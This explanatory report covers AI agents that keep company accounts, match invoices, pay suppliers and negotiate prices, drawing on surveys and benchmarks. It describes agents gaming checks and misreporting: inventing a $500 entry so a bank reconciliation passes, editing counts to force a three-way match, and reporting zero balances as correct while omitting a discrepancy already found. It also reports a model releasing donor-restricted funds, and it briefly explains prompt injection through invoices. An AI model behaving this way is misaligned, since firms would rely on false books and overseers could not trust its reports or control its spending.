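# Software agents that manage a firm's money and materials: what they can do, how they fail and what oversight they need

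## What it means for software to manage money and materials

Companies have used software to keep accounts and pay bills for decades, and for most of that time it followed fixed instructions. Since 2025 a growing number of accounting and payment companies have offered AI agents for the same work. An agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions through tools. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language, and a tool is any connection that lets it do more than produce text, such as posting an entry in the accounts or sending a payment. Agents now read invoices, compare them with orders, draft entries for the accounts and, in a few products, spend money on a company card. This report also covers materials, because a delivery of stock or equipment usually creates a debt to a supplier.

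### One purchase, from budget to monthly report

In December, the managers of an imaginary furniture maker set a budget, the firm's plan for what it will spend over the coming year. One line allows $60,000 for metal fittings. In March the workshop runs low on hinges and asks for 500 at $8 each. A manager compares the request with the budget line and approves it. A buyer then sends the supplier a purchase order, a document stating what the firm wants to buy, how many, at what price and by when. If the supplier accepts, the two companies generally have a contract.

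The delivery comes a week later. Warehouse staff count 480 hinges and enter that number in a record of goods received. The supplier's invoice is for all 500, or $4,000. Before paying, the accounts staff check the invoice against the purchase order and the record of goods received, a procedure called the three-way match. The match fails because the quantities differ. The firm owes $3,840 for 480 hinges, so somebody has to ask the supplier for a corrected invoice.

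When the corrected invoice arrives, a bookkeeper enters it in the ledger, the firm's record of all transactions. Every entry must have equal debits and credits. The bookkeeper debits stock by $3,840, because the firm now owns more hinges, and credits accounts payable by the same amount, because it owes its suppliers more. When the firm pays at the end of April, another entry debits accounts payable and credits cash, which clears the debt. Checking that debits equal credits catches some arithmetic errors, but it doesn't catch a wrong entry that balances, such as one that debits office repairs instead of stock.

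At the end of each month, the staff reconcile the books by comparing two independent records, such as the ledger and the bank statement, and explaining every difference. A payment dated 30 April in the ledger and 2 May on the bank statement needs only a note, but a payment that is on the bank statement and not in the ledger needs an investigation. Reconciliation is part of the month-end close, in which the staff complete, correct and lock the accounts. The close produces a report comparing actual spending with the budget, which managers use to decide what to buy next.

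In accounting, an internal control is any procedure that prevents or detects errors and fraud in a firm's accounts and use of assets. The manager's approval, the warehouse count, the three-way match and the reconciliation are all internal controls. Another is segregation of duties, the rule that no one person or system may request, approve, carry out and record the same transaction. An employee with all four powers could invent a supplier, approve its bill, pay the money into a private account and book the cost as repairs. The rule matters for agents because a firm that connects one agent to its purchasing, banking and accounting systems can give it all four powers without anyone deciding to.

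### Rules, assistants and agents

Rule-based automation is software that follows fixed instructions and gives the same output for the same input. One such instruction is "If the invoice agrees with the order and the delivery to within $10, schedule payment for the due date." Staff can test the software thoroughly before they rely on it. But if a supplier bills hinges by the box and the order lists them individually, the quantities don't match and a person has to deal with the invoice.

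An assistant answers questions and makes suggestions, and a person does the rest. For example, Microsoft's Copilot could suggest a bank reconciliation, but a person still opened the record and decided what to do, according to an ITWeb article from the Microsoft partner Braintree.

Agents also act. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes an agent for supplier invoices that receives general instructions in plain language. It reads the captions and data on each page of the accounting system and works out the next step from them, instead of following a sequence programmed in advance. If the system rejects an entry, the agent can read the error message, change the input and try again. This makes the agent useful for cases the rule can't handle, such as the box of hinges. It also means that nobody can list beforehand everything the agent will do, and that an entry the agent has adjusted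 until the system accepts it may still be wrong.

AI tools can also give inconsistent answers. Datarails, a finance-software company, polled 270 chief financial officers (CFOs) in 2026 about AI tools in general, and 56% said they had seen AI give colleagues different answers from the same prompt and data, according to ITPro's *Finance teams are wasting a quarter of their week checking AI slop*.

Real products mix these techniques. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, the agent can identify the supplier behind an invoice by matching a tax registration number exactly or by comparing names and addresses. When exact matching fails, it uses AI to search past transactions.

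### Five levels of authority

An agent's authority level describes how far the firm permits it to act on a given task. This authority is separate from the agent's ability to do the task.

| Authority level | What the agent may do | Finance example |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Look at records and report on them, without changing anything | Lists the supplier invoices that fall due this week |
| Recommend | Propose an action, which a person then carries out | Suggests paying the hinge supplier ten days early to earn a discount |
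| Prepare for approval | Complete the work up to the final step, which a person must approve | Drafts the entry for the $3,840 invoice |
| Act within limits | Carry out actions alone, inside bounds that people set beforehand | Buys drill bits on a card with a $200 cap |
| Act without routine review | Carry out actions that no person regularly checks | Moves cash between the firm's bank accounts every evening |

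The level belongs to the task. One agent may read bank balances, prepare invoices and have no power to pay anyone.

One agent that prepares work for approval is the Payables Agent in Business Central, Microsoft's accounting and business-management system. It starts when an email with a PDF invoice reaches a mailbox it monitors. Text-recognition software extracts the details, and the agent looks for the supplier in the firm's records. If it cannot identify the supplier with confidence, it stops and asks a designated employee, the agent supervisor. The supervisor may tell it to create a new supplier record, but the agent creates the record as blocked, and no invoice from that supplier can go further until a person unblocks it. Microsoft explains that firms usually approve a new supplier and its bank account by phoning the supplier's finance department, which the agent cannot do. For a known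 supplier, the agent proposes an account for each line of the invoice and gives its reasons. A person then reviews the draft and turns it into a purchase invoice. Microsoft states that the agent never posts an invoice without explicit human approval, and that it works under its own user name so that the log separates its actions from those of employees.

According to the overview, Microsoft intends to make some review steps optional in time, depending on how the customer configures the agent, while the FAQ treats turning a draft into an invoice as a high-risk action with mandatory approval. A firm therefore has to check its own settings to know how much its staff still see. The sources also disagree about whether the agent supports three-way matching. Microsoft's overview lists purchase order matching and anomaly detection as unsupported features, but Stoneridge Software's *Automate the Gaps*,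 a page from a company that helps firms install the product, describes the agent as supporting three-way matching. Neither page carries a date, and the feature may be newer than Microsoft's list. Without the match, the agent would prepare a tidy draft for 500 hinges, and the reviewer would be the only safeguard against paying for the missing 20.

Other uses of agents can stop at the same level. In *Four AI agent use cases for finance teams* (2026), published by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), a consultant describes an agent that matches thousands of invoices to orders and receipts, picks out the mismatches and drafts queries to suppliers. An accountant then clears the exceptions. The consultant, who sells such work, is describing what a firm can set up and gives no measured error rate.

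Company cards for agents go one level further, to acting within limits. Mercury, a financial technology company, lets a person create a card that an agent can use without anyone approving each purchase. The firm sets the budget, the permitted merchants and the spending categories. The system declines anything else, and the agent cannot raise its own limit, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards*. *Agent Cards*, from Mercury's competitor Ramp, describes a card number that works once, at one merchant and up to the requested amount. A card from the payments company Sunrate combines two levels, letting payments that comply with the firm's rules go through and sending riskier ones to a person, according to The Paypers' *Sunrate launches Agentic Card for AI agents*.

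Some firms had let agents spend before these products existed. Mercury's chief executive has said customers were already issuing ordinary virtual cards to agents by hand. Oobit, another card issuer, says agents usually use a shared virtual card, or somebody's personal card typed into a configuration file, with no separate limits or records for the agent. Oobit has a commercial interest in this account, which appears in The Paypers' *Oobit launches programmable corporate cards for AI agents*, because it sells a replacement, but the account fits what Mercury's chief executive described.

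### Why company money is a demanding setting

Programmers, who have used agents more than anyone else, can usually undo a mistake by restoring an earlier version of a file. Payments are harder to undo. Once a bank transfer has reached the wrong account, the payer generally needs the recipient's cooperation, or help from a bank or a court, to get the money back, and a thief will have already moved it. Reversing the ledger entry does not bring back the cash. People and companies bear the loss, since software cannot owe anyone money.

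Errors in the books carry forward, because each month starts from the balances of the month before. Suppose that in March an agent records the $3,840 of hinges as office repairs. March's costs are then $3,840 too high, and the recorded stock is $3,840 too low. In May the firm sells the cupboards that contain the hinges, has no hinge cost to set against the sale, and reports $3,840 too much profit. The two errors cancel out over the year, which makes them harder to notice. By then managers may have cut spending in response to March's inflated costs, and software that uses the same records to order stock may have bought hinges the firm already had.

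Fraudsters can also trick a firm into sending cash to the wrong account. A common fraud needs only one false supplier request, such as a notice that the supplier has changed banks. PYMNTS's *Accounts Payable Fraud in the Age of AI*, produced in November 2026 with the payments company Bottomline, surveyed 150 US treasury and finance executives. Of these, 68% thought AI gives fraudsters the upper hand, and only 12% strongly agreed that their approval controls keep up with the speed and volume of payments. Bottomline has a commercial interest in the subject, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

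Using an agent adds the risk of prompt injection, in which someone places text in material the agent reads, such as an invoice or email, and the agent wrongly treats it as an instruction. An agent that handles invoices cannot avoid this risk by ignoring text from strangers, because its job requires reading it. Microsoft recommends keeping the Payables Agent's mailbox internal, so that employees see each invoice first and can spot fraud before forwarding it. The company has also tested the agent with malicious invoices but does not give the results in its FAQ.

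### What firms use and permit in late 2026

Most adoption figures come from surveys, which may cover what a firm does now, what it permits, or what an executive would be willing to permit. PYMNTS's much-quoted *CFOs Push AI Forward but Keep a Hand on the Wheel* (2025) covers both present use and willingness. It reports on a survey of 60 CFOs of US firms with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, conducted between 23 and 31 October 2025. Of these CFOs, 45% already had AI continuously monitoring working capital and cash flows, and 22% used it to coordinate finance work across systems. Just over half (52%) would let autonomous AI recommend changes to liquidity (the cash a firm has ready to use) or to the timing of payments. Fewer than one in three would let it reallocate budgets or run the month-end close.

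The sample was only 60 CFOs, so 52% is 31 people, and even a perfectly random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The figures are also a year old, although PYMNTS has since repeated them in an article about agent cards. PYMNTS attributes the drop from 52% to under a third to the complexity of the tasks, which may be right. But the liquidity question was about recommending and the budget question was about doing, so CFOs who let AI advise but require people to decide would have produced the same pattern. There was interest in the budget task, since PYMNTS reported separately that 43% of the same CFOs expected large efficiency gains from AI that reallocates budgets.

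Permission to move budgets seems even rarer. In a survey of 1,500 CFOs released in September, IBM (2026) found that only 6% allow AI to recommend or carry out capital reallocations within set limits.

Broader surveys give higher and less consistent numbers. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) reports a December survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders, in which 41% of organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions and 21% let them initiate financial transactions. A November PYMNTS study of large US companies found tighter limits. Although 89% use agentic AI, 78% would limit agents to reading company directories, and just 20% would let them complete tasks with approval or act independently. The surveys covered different populations and asked different questions, so a firm that lets one agent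 start payments and limits the rest to reading could truthfully give answers that fit either result.

EY also reports that 99% of organisations had an agent problem or near miss in the past year. Because that figure includes near misses and the survey did not measure severity, it is a very poor guide to losses. The more informative finding is that only 6% could monitor most or all of their agents, detect their errors and recover from them.

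Records of what agents actually did are much scarcer. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, sampled 998,481 tool calls (individual actions requested by the company's customers' agents) from late 2025 and early 2026. Nearly half were in software engineering, and no more than a few per cent were in finance. Across all fields, 73% of the calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible.

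Those last two figures do not apply to payments, because code dominates the sample and a payment is harder to undo than most edits. The data also come from a single provider, Anthropic, whose own model classified them. Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades in its records took place. The sample predates the general release of the Payables Agent, which began reaching customers in May 2026 according to ITWeb, so it does not measure how much finance work has moved to agents since then.

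## Recording transactions and closing the books

Most evidence on how well agents keep books comes from tests, and the results vary widely. The best models of autumn 2026 pass nine out of ten tasks in one accounting test. In another, published in July, the best model got a task completely right on about one attempt in ten. Much of the gap comes from differences between the tasks. How much an error matters depends on whether it gets noticed, and that varies between the five steps of bookkeeping: classifying a transaction, posting an entry, reconciling the bank account, recording accruals and closing the month.

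### What can expose a mistake at each step

Classifying a transaction means choosing the account it belongs to. A $450 payment to Staples, which sells office supplies, normally goes to the office supplies account. The bank statement can confirm the amount, date and payee, but not the account, because the bank doesn't know what the firm bought or why. An invoice helps, but one for hinges doesn't show whether the firm used them in cupboards for sale or on its own workshop doors. Often no outside record can prove a classification wrong, and the error is found only if somebody thinks a monthly total looks odd.

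When an entry is posted, accounting software generally rejects it if its debits and credits differ, and a firm can add its own rules. O'Reilly's *14–15. Use Automated Error-Checking*, part of an accounting manual, describes systems that reject any entry over $1 million, or any entry to retained earnings (profits kept from earlier years), unless a person with the right password overrides the rejection. Such rules stop unusual entries but let through an ordinary-looking entry to the wrong account, which seems to be the most common mistake models make.

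*Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026), a test of accounting for digital currencies, counted the failures in 4,248 runs. In 2,328 of them the model used an account that the reference answer did not use, while only 198 runs contained a wrong amount. Of the runs with a wrong account, 2,141 had the right number of lines, so the model had usually swapped one account for another. Software can easily check arithmetic, but arithmetic was rarely the problem in these runs. Digital currencies are awkward to account for, so a furniture maker's agent may make these errors in different proportions.

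Bank reconciliation is the best check of the five, because the bank keeps its record independently of the firm. It exposes a payment that the agent entered twice, left out or recorded at the wrong amount. But it doesn't show that the hinges were wrongly booked as office repairs, because the same cash left the bank either way.

An accrual records a cost or income in the month it belongs to, before the invoice or the money arrives. The furniture maker uses electricity throughout April and gets the bill in the middle of May. At the end of April, the bookkeeper debits electricity expense and credits a liability for an estimated $900. If the bill is for $1,150, the costs recorded for April were $250 too low. The bill is an independent record of the cost, but it arrives after April's books have closed.

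Other month-end adjustments vary in how fully they can be checked. A 12-month insurance policy that costs $12,000 supports an expense of $1,000 a month, which anyone can check against the policy document on file. A firm whose customers owe it $250,000, and which expects never to collect 3% of that, needs an allowance of $7,500 for bad debts. If the books already hold $4,500, it adds $3,000. Anyone can check that arithmetic, but the 3% is a judgement that can be tested only against customers' later payments.

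To close the month, staff compare detailed lists with the totals in the ledger, look for unexpected differences from the budget and the previous month, and lock the accounts. Nearly all of these comparisons are between two of the firm's own records, so they miss a wrong entry that feeds both. A correction made after the lock usually goes into a later month, which then includes an amount that doesn't belong to it.

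### A reconciliation that matches for the wrong reason

Suppose the bank statement at the end of May shows $104,200 and the furniture maker's ledger shows $103,700. The firm has told its agent that the two must agree before it closes the month's books. The agent finds no explanation for the $500 difference, so it debits cash and credits "other income" for that amount. The entry balances, the ledger now shows $104,200 and the check passes.

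The check only compares two totals, so any $500 entry in the right direction would pass. Perhaps a customer paid a $500 invoice and nobody recorded the payment. The correct entry would then have credited accounts receivable, the money that customers owe the firm. With the agent's entry, the firm counts the income twice, once when it sent the invoice and again in May, and its records still show the invoice as unpaid. The firm may not find out until it sends a reminder and the customer complains.

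Or perhaps the firm sent a supplier a $500 cheque that the supplier hasn't paid in yet. Then the ledger was already right and needed no entry. When the cheque clears in June, the bank balance falls by $500, leaving the ledger $500 too high. An agent that works the same way will then book a $500 expense to bring it down. The two made-up entries cancel out, but both months' profits are wrong.

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in a controlled experiment, using bundles of invoices, contracts, bank statements and other documents from invented companies. The models had to write the journal entries (the individual entries in the ledger) and draw up a balance sheet, which lists what a firm owns and owes on a given date. In 230 of the 710 cases, the documents contradicted each other, and the right answer was to report the contradiction and produce no balance sheet.

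In one version, the researchers ran a model's entries through a ledger program, showed the model where its balance sheet differed from its own entries, and allowed one revision. Across three model families, the share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. But the models got worse at identifying contradictions. Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate fell by 52 points, Qwen 3 235B's by 17, and Gemini 3 Flash's by 13, though Gemini's drop could be chance. Tumpati and colleagues attribute the decline to the list of differences, which they say pushes a model to make the figures agree when it should be checking whether the documents can agree at all.

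The models that lost most were already weak at spotting contradictions, and none of the three is a leading model today, so a better one may be less affected. But a firm that tells an agent only that the totals must match gives it much the same feedback.

A firm could instead require the agent to cite a bank line and a document for every reconciling entry, and to leave the difference open if it can't. A person or another program would still have to check the citations. Of the entries that Gemini 3 Flash wrote with the right accounts and amount, 52% cited the wrong documents. A stronger instruction to cite properly lowered that figure by only 1.4 percentage points. Giving the model only the relevant documents lowered it by 26.4 points, which suggests that the model was picking the wrong evidence rather than ignoring the instruction.

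An agent can reconcile two records without inventing anything and still miss that both are wrong. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), which presents a test that the company Mercor built with the card provider Ramp, describes a task set in a small law firm. The firm had paid contract lawyers $23,500 for work on a client's case. Its own rules required it to record this as an asset, because it expected to recover the money, but the books showed an expense. Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 had to reconcile the list of such recoverable costs with the matching ledger account, and both showed zero. The model reported that they agreed, pointed out a $2,950 labelling problem and concluded that the ledger needed no adjustment.

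The two zeros agreed because the $23,500 was missing from both. The model had found the relevant bills but never opened the document that set out the recovery terms, and it treated the zero balance as evidence that nothing was wrong. A reviewer who saw only the final answer, with several other balances correctly tied out, would have had little reason to doubt it.

### How errors accumulated over a year of books

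AccountingBench, the best-known test of a whole year's bookkeeping, dates from July 2025. Penrose, a company that sells accounting software, had models close the books month after month using a year of financial data from a real software business with revenue in the millions. It then compared their balances with those of a certified public accountant. According to results quoted in Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month, but later balances were out by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

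The models' first mistakes were small. They put some transactions in the wrong category and recorded others before fully interpreting the source data. According to Public Accountant, once errors were in the books, the models became confused and gave up trying to fix them, which introduced more errors. Uncorrected mistakes also carried forward into the next month's figures.

Rough arithmetic suggests that the models' work got worse after the first month as the books got messier. If each month had added a new error of 1%, always in the same direction, the balances would have been about 12% or 13% out after a year. In practice some errors cancel, which would make the gap smaller. The actual gap was above 15%, which fits the description of models giving up.

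Public Accountant doesn't report whether any of the models invented entries to force a match, but models of that period could invent transactions even without pressure to balance. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) examined the notes that agents kept while working through accounting problems. The most common fault was leaving transactions out, and the paper also lists duplicates and transactions that never happened. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded a payment with the note "sandwich", although that word never appeared in the conversation. An agent that keeps its own notes can later treat such an entry as fact.

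AccountingBench no longer shows what current models can do, since every model it tested is more than a year old. Its design is still unusual, because newer bookkeeping tests use separate tasks or a single month-end, and long simulations of whole businesses mostly test planning and selling. A high score on either doesn't show that the drift has gone away.

### Scores on newer models

DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* is the test that its maker updates most often. DualEntry sells accounting software too. The test has 101 tasks in eight areas, and the scores have climbed quickly:

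| Round in 2026 | Highest overall score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| March | 77.3% | GPT-5.4 |
| April | 79.2% | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| August | 84.2% | Grok 4.5 |
| October | 91.1% | Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Neon |

The March score comes from DualEntry's *AI Accounting Benchmark* (2026). DualEntry's *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks* reports a best score of 66% in an earlier round.

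Software agents used to be weaker at the month-end close than at recording transactions. *Claude Opus 4.7 Dethrones GPT-5.4 on Accounting AI Benchmark* (Nestares, 2026) reported that Opus 4.7 scored 92% on classification and journal entries but only 50% on the close. People still quote the 50% figure, but it is out of date. In October, Kimi K3 scored 91.7% on the close (11 of 12 tasks) and Gemini 4 Argon scored 83.3%. With so few tasks, one answer changes the score by about eight points.

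Better models may not explain all of the rise. In August, *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)* (Abaza, 2026) reported 80.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 72.3% for the newer Claude Opus 5, so a newer model isn't always better at bookkeeping. The test conditions may also have differed between rounds. DualEntry now numbers the versions of its test and warns against combining results from incompatible ones. The October round is the best one to use because every model in it worked under the same conditions.

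That round is also easier than its headings suggest. A task under "month-end close" may be the bad-debt calculation above, with every figure supplied in the question, and the leading model takes 18 seconds on average. The model saves its entries as drafts and never posts them, so an error can't carry into later balances. It passes a task if it earns at least 80% of the marks in two out of three runs, so a passing answer can still contain a wrong detail. Argon passed 86.1% of the tasks in all three runs, while Grok 4.7 passed only 74.3%, despite an overall score of 88.1%.

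APEX-Accounting is much more demanding. Its 160 tasks take place in ten invented companies, each frozen at a month-end. The agent receives a short request that doesn't list the relevant files, and it must find and read an average of 7.5 files per task. Accounting professionals wrote the tasks and an average of nearly 14 marking criteria for each. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first, meeting 56.4% of the criteria and getting a task completely right on 9.5% of attempts. When Benchek and colleagues ran every task eight times, no model got more than 2.6% of tasks completely right all eight times, and 58% of tasks were never fully solved by any model.

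Claude Fable 5 had scored 83.2% in DualEntry's August round, so the same model can look nearly ready on one test and far from ready on another. The tests are biased in opposite directions. Benchek and colleagues began with 599 candidate tasks, on which leading models scored well, and kept only those from the companies whose tasks gave models the most trouble. Their result therefore reflects the hardest part of a bookkeeper's month. DualEntry's sample tasks look more like textbook exercises. A firm's real work lies somewhere between, and I expect far more of it to be routine than hard, but neither test measures the proportions.

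Most of the mistakes in APEX-Accounting were errors of judgement. Among 74 poor runs by the three best models, faulty reasoning accounted for between 59% and 79% of each model's failures, and none involved the use of a tool. Claude Fable 5, for example, treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes another pattern, in which a model finds a discrepancy early and then omits or contradicts it in the final journal entry. Better search won't fix that, and software designed for accounting agents raised scores by an average of only 1.2 points.

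Older academic tests show the same drop in performance from simple tasks to connected ones. *FinMaster* (2025) covered 183 kinds of task, and models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini scored 96% on basic financial literacy but 40% on complex tasks, where an early miscalculation made later results wrong. In FinBalance, no model got more than 46% of the balance sheets exactly right. DeepSeek Chat's entries added up to the correct balance sheet in 47.3% of cases, but the model reported it correctly in 6.7%. An ordinary ledger program would have added up those entries without error, so a firm should use one for that step instead of a language model.

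*Finch* (2026) tests agents on real files, which are messier. It drew on 172 finance and accounting workflows with 1,710 spreadsheets, and human graders passed GPT 5.1 Pro on 38.4% of the workflows. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on 106 long tasks across 23 working business software systems, and scores partial progress separately from full completion. The distinction matters when closing the books, because an agent that completes nine steps out of ten may leave accounts that somebody has to fix.

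Results are more encouraging when accountants stay in charge. Public Accountant describes a Stanford–MIT study of firms with AI bookkeeping tools, in which accountants finalised the month's books 7.5 days sooner on average, with no fall in quality. The study supports having agents prepare work for accountants, but it provides little evidence on whether agents should close the books alone.

### Small error rates and large volumes

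Vendors make their boldest claims about classifying transactions. In 2025 Digits, which sells an automated ledger, tested 19 models on 17,792 real transactions, and no general-purpose model reached 70% accuracy. Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants*, an undated page about a later test, reports that five models beat outsourced accountants on 2,000 transactions from four businesses. The best of the five scored 81%, or 87% with extra tools and instructions, and Digits' own product scored 97.8%.

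An independent panel of accountants did the scoring, to the company's credit, but Digits chose the comparison and sells the winning product. Outsourced accountants are also fairly easy to outperform; a bookkeeper who has handled one firm's transactions for years would be harder. Outperforming people doesn't make a model's output safe to post. A model that is 81% accurate gets 380 of the 2,000 transactions wrong, and one that is 97.8% accurate still gets 44 wrong.

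An agent that posts 99.5% of entries correctly would still make 10 errors a month at a firm with 2,000 monthly postings. If nobody corrected them, they would add up to 120 over a year. To average one error a month, the agent would need to be right 99.95% of the time.

The effect of ten errors depends on what they are. Recording ten boxes of stationery in the wrong account won't change any decision, but booking a $40,000 machine as a repair could turn a profitable month into a loss. The bank reconciliation should catch a duplicate payment or a wrong amount. If the agent's errors resemble those in *Crypto Accounting Bench*, though, most of the ten will be correct amounts in the wrong accounts, and the books will still match the bank statement.

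## Buying from suppliers and paying them

In purchasing, an agent's errors can cost the firm cash as well as distort its accounts. Most purchasing checks are simple comparisons that fixed rules can make, so an agent is mainly useful for writing to suppliers and sorting out invoices that don't match.

### The steps of a purchase

| Step | What fixed rules already do | What an agent can add |
|---|---|---|
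| Choose and register a supplier | Check the format of a tax number and look for the same number on file | Summarise competing quotes and ask for missing documents |
| Negotiate | Apply a standard discount or payment term | Discuss price and terms in ordinary language |
| Order | Turn an approved request into a purchase order and reject it if it exceeds the budget | Work out which part a request for "the same hinges as last spring" refers to |
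| Confirm receipt | Record a barcode scan and compare the count with the order | Read a handwritten delivery note and write to the supplier about a shortage |
| Match the invoice | Compare quantities, prices and totals | Recognise that "2 boxes" means 100 units, and look for the reason behind a mismatch |
| Release payment | Pay approved invoices on the due date, to the account on file | Answer a supplier who asks when the money will arrive |

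An agent adds almost nothing to the last step, sending the payment. Once somebody has approved an invoice, the amount, account and date are settled. Sending the money then takes no judgement, so using a language model for it only adds a chance of error.

Firms would also need agents less if suppliers sent better-structured documents. PYMNTS's *Agentic B2B Is Here. Are Your Contracts and Invoices Ready?* argues that companies should write contracts and invoices as structured data, with a separate field for each price and payment term, because software struggles with wording that people are meant to interpret. Ordinary rule-based software could then read most invoices. That is some way off, since PYMNTS's research found that 83% of companies haven't fully automated their accounts receivable (billing customers and collecting payment).

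Some suggested uses for agents don't require an agent. ICAEW gives the example of an agent that alerts the accounts team when a regular monthly invoice hasn't arrived by the 28th, but a calendar reminder would do that just as well.

### A three-way match with two faults

Suppose the furniture maker orders 100 drawer runners at $12 each. Warehouse staff count 96 on arrival, and the supplier's invoice is for 100 at $12.40 each.

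| Record | Units | Unit price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | 100 | $12.00 | $1,200 |
| Goods received | 96 | | |
| Invoice | 100 | $12.40 | $1,240 |
| Amount owed | 96 | $12.00 | $1,152 |

The invoice is $88 too high. The four missing runners account for $48 at the agreed price, and the other $40 comes from billing all 100 runners at 40 cents above that price. Rule-based software can calculate these amounts, but it can't explain either difference. The missing runners may be in a second parcel, or the warehouse may have miscounted. The supplier may have got the price wrong, or it may have emailed a price increase that a buyer accepted but never entered in the system.

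An agent with access to the emails and delivery notes can look for these explanations much faster than a clerk, then draft a message asking the supplier for a corrected invoice of $1,152. A person still has to decide what to do about the $88. The firm could hold the whole invoice, pay $1,152 and dispute the rest, or accept the higher price. If it accepts the price and the missing units turn up, it will owe the full $1,240.

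The agent shouldn't be able to edit the order or the warehouse count. If it could, it could make all three records agree by changing the count from 96 to 100 and the order price from $12 to $12.40, much as an invented $500 entry can make a bank reconciliation agree.

Firms rarely demand an exact match, because a one-cent rounding difference would then hold up a payment. They set a tolerance, the largest difference the software will ignore. Suppose the furniture maker allows 5% on quantity and 5% on price. The invoice bills for 4.2% more units than arrived, at a price 3.3% above the order, so it passes both tests. The two differences multiply, so the firm pays 7.6% more than it owes. A $100 limit on the difference between the invoice total and the amount owed would also let the $88 overcharge through, but a $10 limit would stop it.

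Fifty such invoices a month would cost the firm $4,400, and a supplier that discovers the tolerance can bill up to it. Dan Kim, finance chief of the invoice-software company Ottimate, warns of item prices that rise slightly each month (Kim, in *How AI is changing the fight against invoice fraud*). The tolerance makes this easy if the software compares each invoice with the previous one instead of the order. With a 3% tolerance, a $12 part could cost $17.11 after twelve monthly increases without any invoice failing the check.

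### Walmart's negotiating chatbot

The best-known example of automated negotiation is at Walmart, which has more than 100,000 suppliers. About 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation. According to *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, by Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, hiring more buyers to negotiate with these small suppliers would have cost more than it gained. Walmart instead tried a chatbot from Pactum. The pilot was in Canada and covered goods and services that Walmart doesn't resell, such as shopping carts and fleet services, according to ASCM, a supply chain association.

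Walmart's chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers, against a target of 20%, and a negotiation took 11 days on average. Walmart saved an average of 1.5% on the spending it negotiated and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023) quotes these results from Harvard Business Review. Talking Logistics treats the 64% as a share of the 100 suppliers invited, while ASCM treats it as a share of those that took part.

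A 1.5% saving is worthwhile if the software costs less than $15,000 per $1 million of purchases. But the firm would not otherwise have negotiated with many of these suppliers, so the pilot doesn't show that a chatbot bargains better than a human buyer. The chatbot also followed structured scripts, so its results are a poor guide to what today's agents would do.

Pactum's own figures are higher. Its co-founder told Fortune (2021) that a large customer like Walmart gained 2.8% to 6.8% in profitability from each deal. In a later release, the company claimed deals with 68% of suppliers and average savings of 3%, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot*. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* also attributes the 3% figure to Pactum. The software may have improved after the pilot, but Pactum has an obvious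 interest in reporting high figures, so I would plan on savings closer to 1.5%.

Walmart still uses Pactum to handle discussions with suppliers about payment terms and discounts, according to Procurement Magazine (2026). Firms differ in how much authority they give such software. According to MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, Walmart lets it settle terms for cheap, frequently bought goods without human approval, while at the shipping company Maersk a person approves the final agreement. Pactum says in *Capture savings* that its customers set the request and the limits once, and its agents then negotiate with every supplier included.

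### When both sides use agents

Walmart's chatbot bargained with people, but as suppliers adopt agents too, more negotiations will have software on both sides. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between LLM agents. The seller's product cost $30 a unit to make, and the buyer could resell it for $60. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. They had ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and if they failed, both got nothing.

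The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The strongest were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, all of which have newer successors or rivals. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, 98.9% of the negotiations ended in a deal. This rate isn't directly comparable with Walmart's 64%, because the agents had nobody else to trade with. A real buyer can go to another supplier, and an agent that almost always agrees may be accepting offers it should refuse.

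Some of the agents agreed to contracts that would lose them money, although their instructions told them to reject such contracts. The weakest group of models produced a loss-making contract in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the strongest. GPT-4o-mini did worst, at 36.2%. In 79% of the loss-making contracts, a buyer had agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods.

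Liang and Xu recommend an automated profit check, especially for weaker models. A firm might as well use one with strong models too, since it is only a short calculation. In a further 1,440 negotiations between the strongest models of different companies, three deals still lost money for one side, and Qwen3-Max was the seller in all three.

An agent that avoids losses can still get a poor price. GPT-5.2 earned an average profit of $931 when it sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 when it was the seller. But between models from different companies, general ability didn't always decide who got the better deal. Qwen3-Max, also a strong model, kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to the other two leading models. A firm choosing an agent to negotiate should test how well it bargains in the role it will have.

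Agents using a larger model also got better prices when they traded real goods. In December 2025, 69 of Anthropic's employees let agents trade their belongings, with $100 each to spend and no human approval of deals. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, according to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some people the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12.

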